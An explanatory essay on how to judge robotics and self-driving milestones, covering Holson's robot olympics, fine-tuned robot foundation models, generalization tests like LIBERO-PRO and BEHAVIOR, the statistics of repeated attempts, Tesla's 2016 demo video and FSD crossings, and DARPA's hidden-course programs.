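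Holson tried to choose tasks that the methods of the time could not do. Robots could already fold towels, he explained, because a towel needs little force, a simple pinch holds it, and an error of a centimeter or two does no harm. He expected tasks with keys and peanut butter to be harder. People who operate a robot from a distance usually can't feel what its hands touch or control its fingers individually, and a robot that imitates them can do no better. Holson thought teams would win the first bronze medals within a month or two and that the hardest tasks might take a year or more. He expected the dress shirt to take three to ten years.

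To win, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot doing the task by itself in no more than ten times the time Holson took. The robot also had to be general-purpose, and Holson explicitly excluded industrial orange peelers. This ruled out machines built for one event, but a team could still train a general-purpose robot for one event as much as it liked. The rules did not require the robot to repeat the task with a different lock or sock.

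IHMC, the Florida institute that had come second at the rescue finals, won the first medal in October, when its robot went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. The robotics company Physical Intelligence then won most of the other medals at once.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, describe these as systems that go through large-scale training before anyone adapts them to specific tasks. The company's version is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out arm movements. It acquires its abilities in three stages:

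1. **Text and images.** Developers start from a model trained on material from the web, which can already recognize a teapot and relate it to water.
2. **Robot data.** They train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, so that it learns to connect what the cameras see with how the arms should move.
3. **Fine-tuning.** For a particular chore, an operator makes the robot do it, often hundreds of times. Each recording pairs the camera images with the operator's commands, and further training adjusts the model until it produces similar commands by itself.

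Like the rescue contest, this method relies on human operators, but they do their work before the run. The robot then repeats on its own what it learned from them.

Physical Intelligence published its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* on December 22, 2025, about three months after Holson's post. Its engineers had fine-tuned their latest model, based on π0.6, on Holson's tasks. Most of the work was collecting data, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. A medal required only one good video, and the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Average progress, which gives credit for partly finished attempts, was 72%.

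### Ten medals or eleven

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credited Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company's report describes ten successes. Its robot also peeled an orange with a metal tool, but Holson had ruled out tools for that task, and the company did not count it. Ten is also consistent with Holson's later list of unclaimed tasks, given that IHMC had claimed a door task and a robot from another company, Sunday Robotics, had rolled a pair of socks.

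The task of using a key also differed from the original. Holson had wanted someone to drop a keyring with at least two keys into the robot's gripper, and the robot to find the right key and line it up without putting the ring down. Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up from a table. Holson gave the company credit but kept a one-handed version of the original open. For some other tasks, the company used arms fixed in place. It argued that a mobile base would not make those tasks harder, and Holson had been undecided about whether to require one.

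The company disclosed all these departures, and most of them matter little. The change to the key task matters more, since Holson had made that task a gold-medal one largely because shifting a key within the hand is difficult.

Even with these departures, the robots disproved some of what Holson, an experienced roboticist, had believed. He had thought that spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, and that keys and socks would require hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Physical Intelligence had used pincer grippers and cameras. A camera on the wrist shows the knife bending and the bread flattening, and these images apparently provide the model with enough information about how hard the robot is pressing.

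### What the nine hours relied on

Physical Intelligence called Holson's list a good test of general ability because somebody else had chosen the tasks, they covered many kinds of handling, and the company believed no earlier robot had done them. A skeptic can answer that the company collected data for exactly those tasks after reading the list, which the rules allowed.

The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had been through the first stage of training but not the second. This baseline completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, so the fine-tuning data was not enough by itself. The earlier robot training must have contributed something useful both for washing a pan and for turning a key, although its developers had not been preparing for either task.

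That is a valuable general ability. The preparation that went into π0.6 helped with ten different chores, whereas the Red Team's 1.8 terabytes of terrain data would have been useless in another desert.

The baseline can't measure how well a team would do if it trained a robot from scratch for a single chore with unlimited time. Rivière and Denain cite a closer test, in which the Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned foundation model with models trained for one task each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. The result supports the company's view that broad training helps, but it also means single-task models could do many of the tasks.

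The pass was therefore good evidence that the model could learn a new chore from a few hours of demonstrations. It was much weaker evidence about how the robot would handle a chore nobody had demonstrated, or even the same chore in another kitchen. Better foundation models will widen this gap for contests like Holson's because they make it easier to prepare for a published task, which makes a pass more likely whether or not the skill works anywhere else.

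### A different sock

Holson told Scientific American that what he had seen was incredibly impressive, but that the skills might fail on "a different table with different lighting" or with a different sock. He estimated that each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data. At that rate, a task trained on nine hours of recordings would need about 90 hours for one such step and 900 for two.

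This was an expert's guess, since nobody had published a test with another sock. Rivière and Denain assessed robots on 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks and concluded that developers across the field rarely demonstrate transfer, so readers should not assume it. In the videos of the robot using a key, they noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which they took as a sign that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The robot was also about five times slower than a person.

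They found two exceptions among the household tasks, both partly from Physical Intelligence. π0.6 had folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home outside its training data. An earlier model, π0.5, had tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes after training on data from about 104 others, and did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. So the company could produce skills that transferred when it collected data in enough places, but Holson's contest gave it no reason to do that for the key.

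### Moving the salad dressing

Researchers can measure a model's fragility by changing the test after training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that many developers use to compare robot models. LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks, with differences in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see.

Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task itself or the background. They tested three models that had scored above 90% on the standard version, including π0.5 and its predecessor π0. When the researchers moved the objects or altered the task, most scores fell to zero. The best score after moving objects was 38%, by π0.5 in one group of tasks.

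The researchers also examined how the robots failed. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle normally stood. The robot made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

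Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had largely memorized their training tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation for π0.5, which had tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The more likely cause is the last stage of training. A model fine-tuned on data in which the salad dressing always stands in one place can learn the task without learning to look for the dressing.

### Score drop

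These experiments suggest a first measure of how general a pass is:

**score drop = (score on the announced test − score on the changed test) / score on the announced test**

The score drop is the fall in a model's score divided by its original score, so strong and weak systems can be compared. A model that falls from 90% to 38% has a score drop of 58%, and one that falls to zero has a drop of 100%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, also measures changes relative to each model's score under normal conditions.

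How much a robot's score drops depends on what the testers change. A robot that ignores its instructions will do just as well when testers reword them, so its score won't drop even though it isn't following them. Zhou and colleagues thought this explained much of the models' apparent stability when instructions changed. Some of the changes therefore have to require a different movement.

The size of the change also matters. It was small in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household chores run from Stanford University. The 2025 edition had 50 tasks that took people 6.6 minutes on average, and entrants received 200 human demonstrations of each. The organizers published ten layouts of every task and withheld ten more. A robot's score on a task was the average share of the goal conditions it met.

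Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe the winning entry and give the scores of the top five teams.

| Team | Published layouts | Secret layouts | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (winner) | 26.1% | 26.0% | Under 1% |
| Comet | 18.3% | 25.1% | None |
| SimpleAI Robot | 19.4% | 15.9% | 18% |
| The North Star | 17.0% | 12.0% | 29% |
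| Embodied Intelligence | 11.1% | 9.5% | 15% |

The winner's score barely changed, which is good evidence that its robot could handle new positions of familiar objects. The other teams' scores are harder to interpret. Comet did much better on the secret layouts, so chance or late software changes may account for some of the drops too.

All the layouts, published or secret, used the same 50 tasks. The winners wrote that the challenge "requires very limited generalization" and built their system accordingly. They started from π0.5, a model that can read instructions, and replaced that ability with 50 learned codes, one for each task, so the finished robot had no way to receive an instruction for a 51st. This made the system faster and simpler, and it had no disadvantage in the contest because the task list was fixed.

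They also added a rule that reopened the gripper if it closed at a stage when it never closed in the demonstrations, which usually meant it had missed the object. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on some tasks.

Training on a fixed list did produce some general behavior. Models trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes. When trained on all 50 tasks, the same design learned, for example, to pick up objects it had dropped, although the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries.

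### Adaptation cost

The second measure is how much data, time and human work it takes to make a system do one more task. This means little without the resulting score. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, and the average success rate was 52%.

The two measures answer different questions, and together they determine how much work a useful robot would take:

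**total preparation = cost per task × number of tasks × number of settings that need new data**

Suppose a household robot needs nine hours of demonstrations for each of 20 chores. If the skills transfer to every home, the total is 180 hours. If each of 100 homes needs its own recordings, the total is 18,000 hours. The drop in the robot's score from one home to the next indicates which total is closer to the truth. A factory that uses a robot in one place can ignore the extra recordings for new settings, but Rivière and Denain point out that a family can't, because nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans.

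Performance on announced tasks is improving quickly. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* doubled the list to 100 tasks and added four new simulated homes to the original three. The organizers again supplied 200 demonstrations of every task, averaging about 20 hours per task. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their second-placed system scored 61.5% on secret layouts and fully completed 41.2% of its attempts. The 2025 winner scored 26.0% and completed 12.4%, even though it had more time per task.

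The task lists differ, so those figures could overstate or understate the progress. The 2025 winners' next entry allows a fairer comparison. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, report that their new model scored 37.1% on the original 50 tasks, up from 26.0%, using the same demonstrations of those tasks. They credit longer training, technical improvements and possibly the data from the 50 additional tasks.

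For 14 tasks on which this model did badly, the team instead gave control of the robot to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Before the evaluation, Astra practiced each task in the simulator one part at a time, compared its failures with human demonstrations, and kept notes on what worked. Nobody changed Astra's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Astra averaged 63.9% on the 14 tasks, compared with 10.8% for the team's own model.

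The team had picked these tasks because its own model was weak at them and, in many cases, because Astra had already done better in trials. The comparison therefore overstates Astra's advantage, though the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

Larchenko and colleagues also tested whether the practice transferred. They moved Astra to layouts it had not practiced on and gave it only its notes for the first attempt. Over the last two days of development, 8 of 17 of these first attempts succeeded. There is no matching success rate for the practiced layouts, so the result does not show whether performance dropped, but a robot replaying memorized movements would probably have done worse.

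Astra needed far less human work per task than a robot that learns by fine-tuning, but it was slow and expensive to run. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. He et al. cite another team, SenseNova, that used Astra with prepared notes on all 100 tasks.

| System | Preparation per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, on real robots | Under 9 hours of demonstrations for most tasks | 52% |
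| He and colleagues, in simulation | About 20 hours of demonstrations | 41% |
| SenseNova with GPT-6 Astra, in simulation | Notes drawn from demonstrations; over 400 minutes of computing, including the attempt | 37% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the systems from the table, and SenseNova made only one attempt at each task. The table does show why a single measure of adaptation effort can mislead. SenseNova replaced most of the training with computing time, and its system still used the organizers' demonstrations.

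Some recent evidence suggests that a general-purpose model can manage without this preparation. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 published robot models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 tasks, without further training on those tasks. The model was still weak at the precise and fast movements needed to use a key or a hammer. Rivière and Denain's February 2026 finding that transfer is rarely shown may already be too pessimistic for slower, less delicate chores.

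### The second list

Holson responded to the early wins with 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. Robots now have to catch a thrown egg, drive a nail flush with the wood, turn to page 67 of a paperback they are holding, and put a cover on a duvet. Robots get 46 minutes for the duvet, a limit based on how long Holson took. One task requires the robot to carry a coffee table through a door with a human partner.

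Holson also fixed a gap in the scoring. Readers had complained that a robot could pass some of the first cleaning tasks by just waving the sponge around. The new list includes a large ketchup spill, which the robot must clean up without leaving residue. But he loosened the rules in one respect, giving up on persuading companies to submit videos at normal speed.

Holson's post names no winners for these tasks, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because he never marked Physical Intelligence's medals on his original post either. In August 2026, though, Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* reported that humanoids struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, a silver-medal task on Holson's second list.

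Competitors have gone back to the first list. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8 Press, April 2026) reported that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had beaten Physical Intelligence's times for the key, the sock and the orange by 25 to 35%. Its robot peeled the orange without a tool, which nobody had managed when Holson wrote his second list. It also learned the sock task from 32% fewer samples. If the company's figures are right, the reduction in samples is the most informative of the three results, because it means the robot needed less data to adapt to a task. The faster times show better performance on tasks that had been public for seven months.

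Holson's second list of tasks is also published, so winning a medal on it will again depend partly on collecting the right recordings. He could learn much more about transfer by mailing each winner a lock or a sock of his own choosing and asking for a second video before he sends the medal. This would be a small addition, since he already mails the medals.

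## One good run out of many

Physical Intelligence needed only one good video for each of Holson's medals. At its robots' average success rate of 52%, three attempts produce at least one good video 89% of the time. The company published its success rate, but many announcements of a "first" don't include one. A first records the best attempt anybody made, not the typical attempt, which is the measure of competence.

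### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt has no effect on the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

**P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

A system that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one clean run in 20 tries. The same applies when the tries are spread across teams. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A team that succeeds will look far better than the teams that fail, even though they all had the same chance.

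Real attempts are rarely so independent. Teams that rely on the same weak sensor tend to fail together, which makes a winner less likely than the formula predicts. A team that fixes a fault after each failure raises p, so its eventual success reflects real improvement, though perhaps only on that route.

A second formula covers the opposite case, a series of runs with no failures. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate f that remains possible after n clean runs is the one that solves (1 − f)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n:

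**f ≈ 3 / n**

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate after a series of runs with no failures. They divide three by the number of runs, which gives the limit at 95% confidence. After 20 clean runs the failure rate could still be about 15%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. The rule doesn't work for a single clean run, where the exact equation gives an upper limit of 95%. It also assumes that nobody has left out the bad runs.

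DARPA's 2005 desert race left little room for picking the best run. Each robot had one try on a day announced in advance, and the public saw the 18 that failed as well as the five that finished.

### No Hands Across America

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015).

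The 98.2% counted only steering, and the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*. Their software, RALPH, used a video camera to find the center of the lane from markings, road edges and oil stains. The route was mostly Interstate highway. Two years later, the university's vans had radar and could control their own throttle and brakes. But *who's driving?*, a 1997 article from the science site The Why Files, reported that the engineers had designed them only for open highways, not for off-ramps or gas stations.

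The researchers did not pick this trip out of many. They built the system in about four months for under $20,000, tested it on shorter drives, including one to Erie and back, then made the crossing and counted the bad miles along with the good. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that they took the wheel on fresh asphalt without lane markings and when shadows or a low sun interfered with the software. Finding such conditions was one purpose of the trip. Pomerleau had been fairly confident that RALPH would work more than 90% of the time, and he and Jochem said at the time that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away.

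A percentage of miles doesn't show how often a person had to step in. The other 52 miles could have been one long stretch of new road or hundreds of brief interventions, and the difference matters to a passenger who wants to sleep. A German team gave more useful numbers that November, after driving from Munich to Odense in Denmark with the computer controlling both speed and steering. Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports more than 1,600 kilometers of automatic driving, with five uninterrupted stretches of over 100 kilometers, the longest about 160. These figures imply that the automatic driving stopped at least nine times or so.

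Neither project had a fleet with a safety record to compare its trip against. Jochem recalled that basically two groups in the world were doing this work.

Percentages also make poor comparisons across the years. In 2015 a car equipped by the parts supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip from San Francisco to New York. Ismail, in *A $1,000 Hands-Free Driving Gadget Drove an Old Prius*, reported the same percentage for a cheap add-on device. The Delphi car handled much more of the driving task than RALPH had in 1995, but its percentage was less than one point higher.

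### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had driven with "no human input at all" and then found a parking space.

In a 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who had worked on the video and later ran Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the team made it. According to a Reuters report on the testimony in Claims Journal (2023), the team chose the route beforehand and mapped it in 3D, drivers took control during test runs, and a car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* adds that the team needed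 several takes to get a run without intervention. The video disclosed none of this. Elluswamy testified that it did not show what production cars could do at the time.

A careful reader could have suspected this within months, because California requires companies to report how often test drivers take over from automated cars. Tesla reported 182 such takeovers, called disengagements, in 550 miles during 2016, or about one every three miles. Harris noted in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that nearly all of them happened over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. An article reposted by Consumer Watchdog said Tesla did this testing mainly to get footage for advertisements.

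Suppose the route was ten miles long and takeovers came at random, at the reported rate. A single run would then have had about a 4% chance of being clean. But 550 miles is enough for 55 such runs, and the chance of at least one clean run in 55 is 87%. The real odds were different, since takeovers cluster at difficult places and engineers can work on those places between takes. Still, a system that needed help every three miles could plausibly have produced a flawless video.

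Waymo (2017) reported 0.2 safety-related disengagements per thousand miles for the same year, more than 1,600 times lower than Tesla's rate. But the companies counted differently. Harris explains that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, and that the company reported only the cases where a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have done something unsafe. The gap was certainly large, but its size can't be calculated from the reports. According to BloombergNEF, Tesla's filing mentioned no collisions. The broken fence doesn't contradict this, because the filing covered public roads and the fence was on Tesla's property.

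Elluswamy said in defense that the team meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system." That is a reasonable purpose for filming a prototype. But viewers need to know about the map and the failed takes to judge even that claim, because a car that can drive one mapped route is much easier to build than one that can drive anywhere. Musk's message also used the present tense, describing what a Tesla does rather than what could be built.

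### Coast to coast without a takeover

The same month, Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the company missed the date. In February 2018 he told analysts that Tesla could have made the trip, but only with "too much specialized code to effectively game it", as Green Car Reports quoted him. The result would have been brittle and worked on only one route. Musk deserves some credit, since Tesla chose to miss the milestone rather than reach it through narrow engineering.

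Tesla owners eventually made the crossing with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software the company had released to customers. It requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In late December 2025, David Moss, a salesman from Washington state, rode in a Model 3 from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina. Teslarati gives the distance as 2,732.4 miles and reports Moss's statement that he never took over, even for parking, and had no close calls. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) said the trip demonstrated the software's "reliability, capability and ease".

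The promised route ended in New York, not Myrtle Beach. In January 2026 Alex Roy, an investor and long-distance driver, completed it with two companions. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that they covered 3,081 miles in 58 hours and 22 minutes, partly through snow. To avoid interrupting the software, they left one man at a Pennsylvania rest stop and let the car make a 90-minute detour to collect him. The software disengaged once, when Roy touched the wheel by accident, so "zero-intervention" is fair if it means that the car never needed help.

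Roy's team had tested each new version of FSD against Musk's claim, and this was the team's first clean crossing. The software had changed between attempts, so the earlier failures were not simply bad luck with the same system, and a success after them is some evidence of progress. But one success doesn't show how often version 14.2.2.3 would finish if the team repeated the trip 20 times.

For Moss's crossing, the relevant number of attempts is the number of owners who would have announced a clean crossing if they had managed one, and nobody knows that number. If FSD needed a takeover every 1,000 miles on average, about 6.5% of crossings would be clean. Fifty owners trying once each would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Moss's crossing alone is therefore compatible with software that usually needs a takeover on the trip.

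Moss's longer record is much better evidence. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉车主达成新纪录！FSD连续行驶2万英里全程无接管* (2026), says the trip was part of a 12,961-mile streak, which ended in January when Moss took over in heavy snow in Wisconsin. A second streak passed 20,000 miles in July and included a crossing of Canada. If the car needed one takeover per 1,000 miles on average, the chance of going 20,000 miles without one would be about one in 500 million, so luck can't plausibly explain the streak. The mileage was checked using a database that reads the car's own data, though a well-known Tesla blogger runs that database.

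The streak still measures the driver's behavior as well as the car's. A live counter resets to zero if the driver brakes or turns the wheel, so someone with 19,000 miles at stake has a reason to wait a little longer before intervening.

### Takeovers and crashes

Counting takeovers is a poor way to tell whether a car would be safe with nobody watching, as AGI Friday's *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention* argues. Its rough benchmarks are that human drivers have a fatal accident about once every 100 million miles, and that good drivers might go 500,000 miles between accidents that are their fault. Applying the rule of three to these figures gives the distances a driverless car would have to cover to show that it is as safe.

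| Evidence | Miles without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Moss's crossing | 2,732 | One in about 900 miles |
| Moss's second streak | 20,000 | One in about 6,700 miles |
| Enough to match good drivers on at-fault accidents | 1.5 million | One in 500,000 miles |
| Enough to match human drivers on fatal accidents | 300 million | One in 100 million miles |

A car that caused an accident every 500,000 miles on average would cross the country without one 99.5% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would do so 94.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so an observer who gave the car a 10% chance of being the safer kind should raise that to about 10.5% after an accident-free crossing. The increase should be even smaller if a human was ready to brake, since the human could have prevented an accident.

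Fleet data would be far more informative, but little was public for Tesla. AGI Friday guessed that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin went 50,000 to 200,000 miles between at-fault accidents, compared with one to two million for Waymo, but said Tesla's figure was very hard to know. Waymo had by then driven more than 150 million miles without a human driver. In November 2025, a month before Moss's trip, Musk conceded that Tesla had not solved unsupervised driving.

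Single bad runs call for the same caution as single good ones. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) each report a fatal crash with Tesla's driver assistance switched on. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's claim in August 2026 that a recent version of FSD had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing. Such reports refute the claim that these failures never happen. Estimating how often they happen would require the miles driven and the details of each crash, and Tesla redacted its data on both fatal crashes.

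### When one good run is enough

Defenders of such milestones reply that a single success is valuable because it shows that something can be done, and for some claims they are right. In the 1990s the US government was funding research into highways with embedded magnets to guide cars, while Carnegie Mellon argued for smarter cars on ordinary roads. One trip across the country, even with its interruptions, was good evidence that a camera could do most of the steering. Likewise, one peanut butter sandwich made without force sensing was enough to refute Holson's belief that the task required it.

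One success can also be enough when failures do little harm and somebody can recognize a success. A mathematician who finds a correct proof on the 20th attempt has still proved the theorem. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up and try again, so its owner benefits from the higher chance of success that the repeated-attempts formula gives. A single success matters more when the task is harmful, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

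Driving is different because passengers depend on every trip and can't retry after a crash. When a company claims reliability, the number of attempts is the most useful thing it can publish with its best run. Announcing the attempt beforehand also helps. Moss posted about his crossing while it was under way, and Roy sent Hurd updates from the road, so neither could have hidden a failure partway through.

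Jochem, who had crossed the country in 1995, told Lindahl (2026) that five years earlier he would not have taken a driverless ride on city streets, because he knew which problems remained. He changed his mind after watching the cars work over time.

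## Testing on courses nobody has seen

A company that films its own car chooses the route, the day and which take to release. In three DARPA programs between the early 2000s and 2021, the organizers chose the course and kept it secret from the teams. In one program, government staff also ran the robots, which were all identical.

Hidden courses make narrow engineering expensive. Roughly:

**cost of narrow preparation = cost per course × number of courses that might come up**

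A team that knows the course has only one to prepare for. In 2005 DARPA revealed the course two hours before the race, so the Red Team prepared for many possible courses by surveying far more desert track than the race would use. If the course could be anywhere in the country, no team could afford to survey every possibility, and the money would be better spent on a robot that can find its own way.

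### PerceptOR

PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics) was a program for vehicles that drive across open country. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six rounds of tests run by a group independent of the developers. The testers told teams little about the courses in advance and did not let the robots' operators see the ground until testing had finished.

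The robots made 296 runs and covered 130 kilometers in 110 hours. Their waypoints were far apart, so they had to choose most of the route themselves. The testers counted emergency stops per kilometer and measured speed, the share of the distance driven autonomously, and the amount of data passing between robot and operator. These measures work best together, because a robot that avoids emergency stops by driving slowly or having its operator steer will do worse on speed or data traffic.

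Over the program, emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22. The data sent to the robots per unit of distance fell by a factor of 46, which suggests that operators were not preventing the stops by doing more of the driving. But some of the improvement may have come from weaker teams leaving. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *PerceptOR*, only one organization, the university's own engineering center, took part in all three phases.

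By the end, the most reliable robot typically crossed desert at 66 centimeters per second, about half walking pace, and drove 90% of the distance autonomously. Stanley averaged about 8.5 meters per second in the 2005 race, 13 times as fast. The vehicles and rules differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much a road and a dense list of waypoints help.

In the unrehearsed runs, the robots also drove into natural dead ends and got stuck, because they could sense only a short distance ahead. Developers who test at home can miss this weakness because they know where the dead ends are and have no reason to send a robot into one. The robots' prepared routines could not handle unexpected situations, and except on dirt roads and fairly open ground, the robots needed repeated help from their operators. So before Stanley's win, anyone who had followed PerceptOR had reason to think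 that a desert track was one of the easier places for a robot to drive.

### The same robot for every team

When each team brings its own vehicle, it is hard to tell good software from a good machine. For its next program, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR, 2004 to 2008), DARPA gave each of eight teams two copies of the same robot. The robot was about the size of a supermarket cart, had a top speed of about 3 mph and cost around $30,000. It navigated mainly with GPS and two pairs of cameras. *Learning Robots*, from NREC, the Carnegie Mellon center that built the robot, reports that teams had four hours of training at the first meeting and got the robot to avoid simple obstacles the same day.

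The robots came with a baseline program, essentially the software that the center had developed for PerceptOR. Teams could replace one part of it, such as obstacle detection, and keep the rest. Jackel, Krotkov and colleagues (2006), in *The DARPA LAGR program*, the organizers' account of the first phase, describe how DARPA used the baseline as a fixed standard for measuring progress. A test cycle took about a month:

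1. Government staff picked a new course about 100 meters long and ran the baseline program on it.
2. The teams sent in their software without seeing the course.
3. Staff loaded each team's software onto a government robot and ran it several times, so that a program that learned from its first run could do better on the next.
4. Staff compared the team's speed with the baseline's.
5. DARPA gave the teams full logs of the runs, so they could work out what had gone wrong.

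The score was:

**relative speed = team's average speed / baseline program's average speed on the same course**

Suppose the baseline averages 0.6 meters per second on grass and 0.2 in thick brush, and a team's software averages 0.9 and 0.4. The team's relative speed is 1.5 on grass and 2 in brush, so it beat the baseline by a larger factor in the brush, even though its robot was slower there. Dividing by the baseline's speed let DARPA compare results from different months even though the courses differed in difficulty.

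### LAGR's results

A team had to beat the baseline by 10% in the last tests of the first phase to enter the second. DARPA set this low target so that teams could try risky ideas. All eight teams passed, at 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline's speed. Because the target was fixed, no team could lose its place to another, and DARPA encouraged them to share methods and even code.

The second-phase target was three times the baseline speed. Yann LeCun, who led New York University's team, said in Scientific American's *No Directions Required* that the best systems ran 2.5 times faster than the baseline; other accounts put the improvement at about threefold. A 2002 review had found that off-road robots took a decade to double their speed in difficult terrain, so the organizers considered LAGR's progress much faster than usual. All the teams used the same vehicle, so the differences in their performance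 came from software.

However, relative speed depends on which obstacles the testers choose. For the last test, in San Antonio, Texas, they placed the goal behind a dead end made of plastic barriers four feet high. A robot that could see only about 25 feet would drive straight in and then have to follow the wall to get out. If the baseline program wastes two-thirds of its time that way, a robot that detects the wall early will score about three without driving any faster. DARPA had good reason to test for this weakness, since the PerceptOR robots had shown it, but a score of three on such a course doesn't mean the robot is three times as fast everywhere.

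Many teams' robots still couldn't see far enough to avoid the trap on the first run. After two runs they had usually mapped the whole wall and went around it, but what they had learned applied only to that wall. Repeating runs on an unfamiliar course let the testers distinguish robots that saw the trap in advance from robots that had to hit it first.

*Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (2008), by researchers at SRI International, reports that their system beat every other team's in the final blind tests, on ground the team had never seen. The researchers could typically give it a goal several hundred meters away and expect it to get there, a longer trip than the courses usually required.

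Teams in San Antonio could also demonstrate particular strengths, and LeCun drove his robot through the crowd without bumping into anyone. Brooks and Fern later proposed nearly the same test for running humanoids, but LeCun's robot moved on wheels at walking pace, and he had chosen the demonstration himself.

### The Subterranean Challenge

After LAGR, a research program with few spectators, DARPA used hidden courses in a large public contest, the Subterranean Challenge, created in 2017. In the scenario, a small rescue team was about to enter a collapsed mine, a damaged subway or a cave. Robots went in first to look for objects such as backpacks, cellphones, gas-filled rooms and mannequins that stood for survivors. According to DARPA's *SubT*, a team earned one point for each object if it reported the right type and a position within five meters. Teams could submit only a limited number of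 reports, so they could not simply guess.

The first event, in August 2019, took place in research mines in Pittsburgh. The second, in February 2020, was in a Washington state nuclear power plant that had never operated. DARPA had to cancel the cave event for real robots because of the pandemic, but held a simulated version. DVIDS's *DARPA Subterranean Challenge Cave Circuit Recap* reports that officials ran software from 16 teams in eight virtual caves, with no human input during the runs.

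The final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in September 2021, combined tunnels, city structures and caves in one course inside a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues write in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that teams could not specialize in one type of environment. Teams had to cope with stairs, mud, smoke and passages that closed behind a robot.

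Only one person per team could communicate with the robots once they were inside. Rock walls blocked the radio signals, so the robots dropped relays as they went. For the 2015 rescue finals, teams had designed their software around blackouts with a known pattern, but underground a connection might last most of the run or disappear in the first few minutes, depending on where the robot went.

### The final

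Each team had an hour to find 40 objects. DARPA (2021) reported that the top two teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, both scored 23 and that the third, MARBLE, scored 18. CERBERUS, a group of universities and companies, won the $2 million first prize because it scored its last point earlier than CSIRO Data61.

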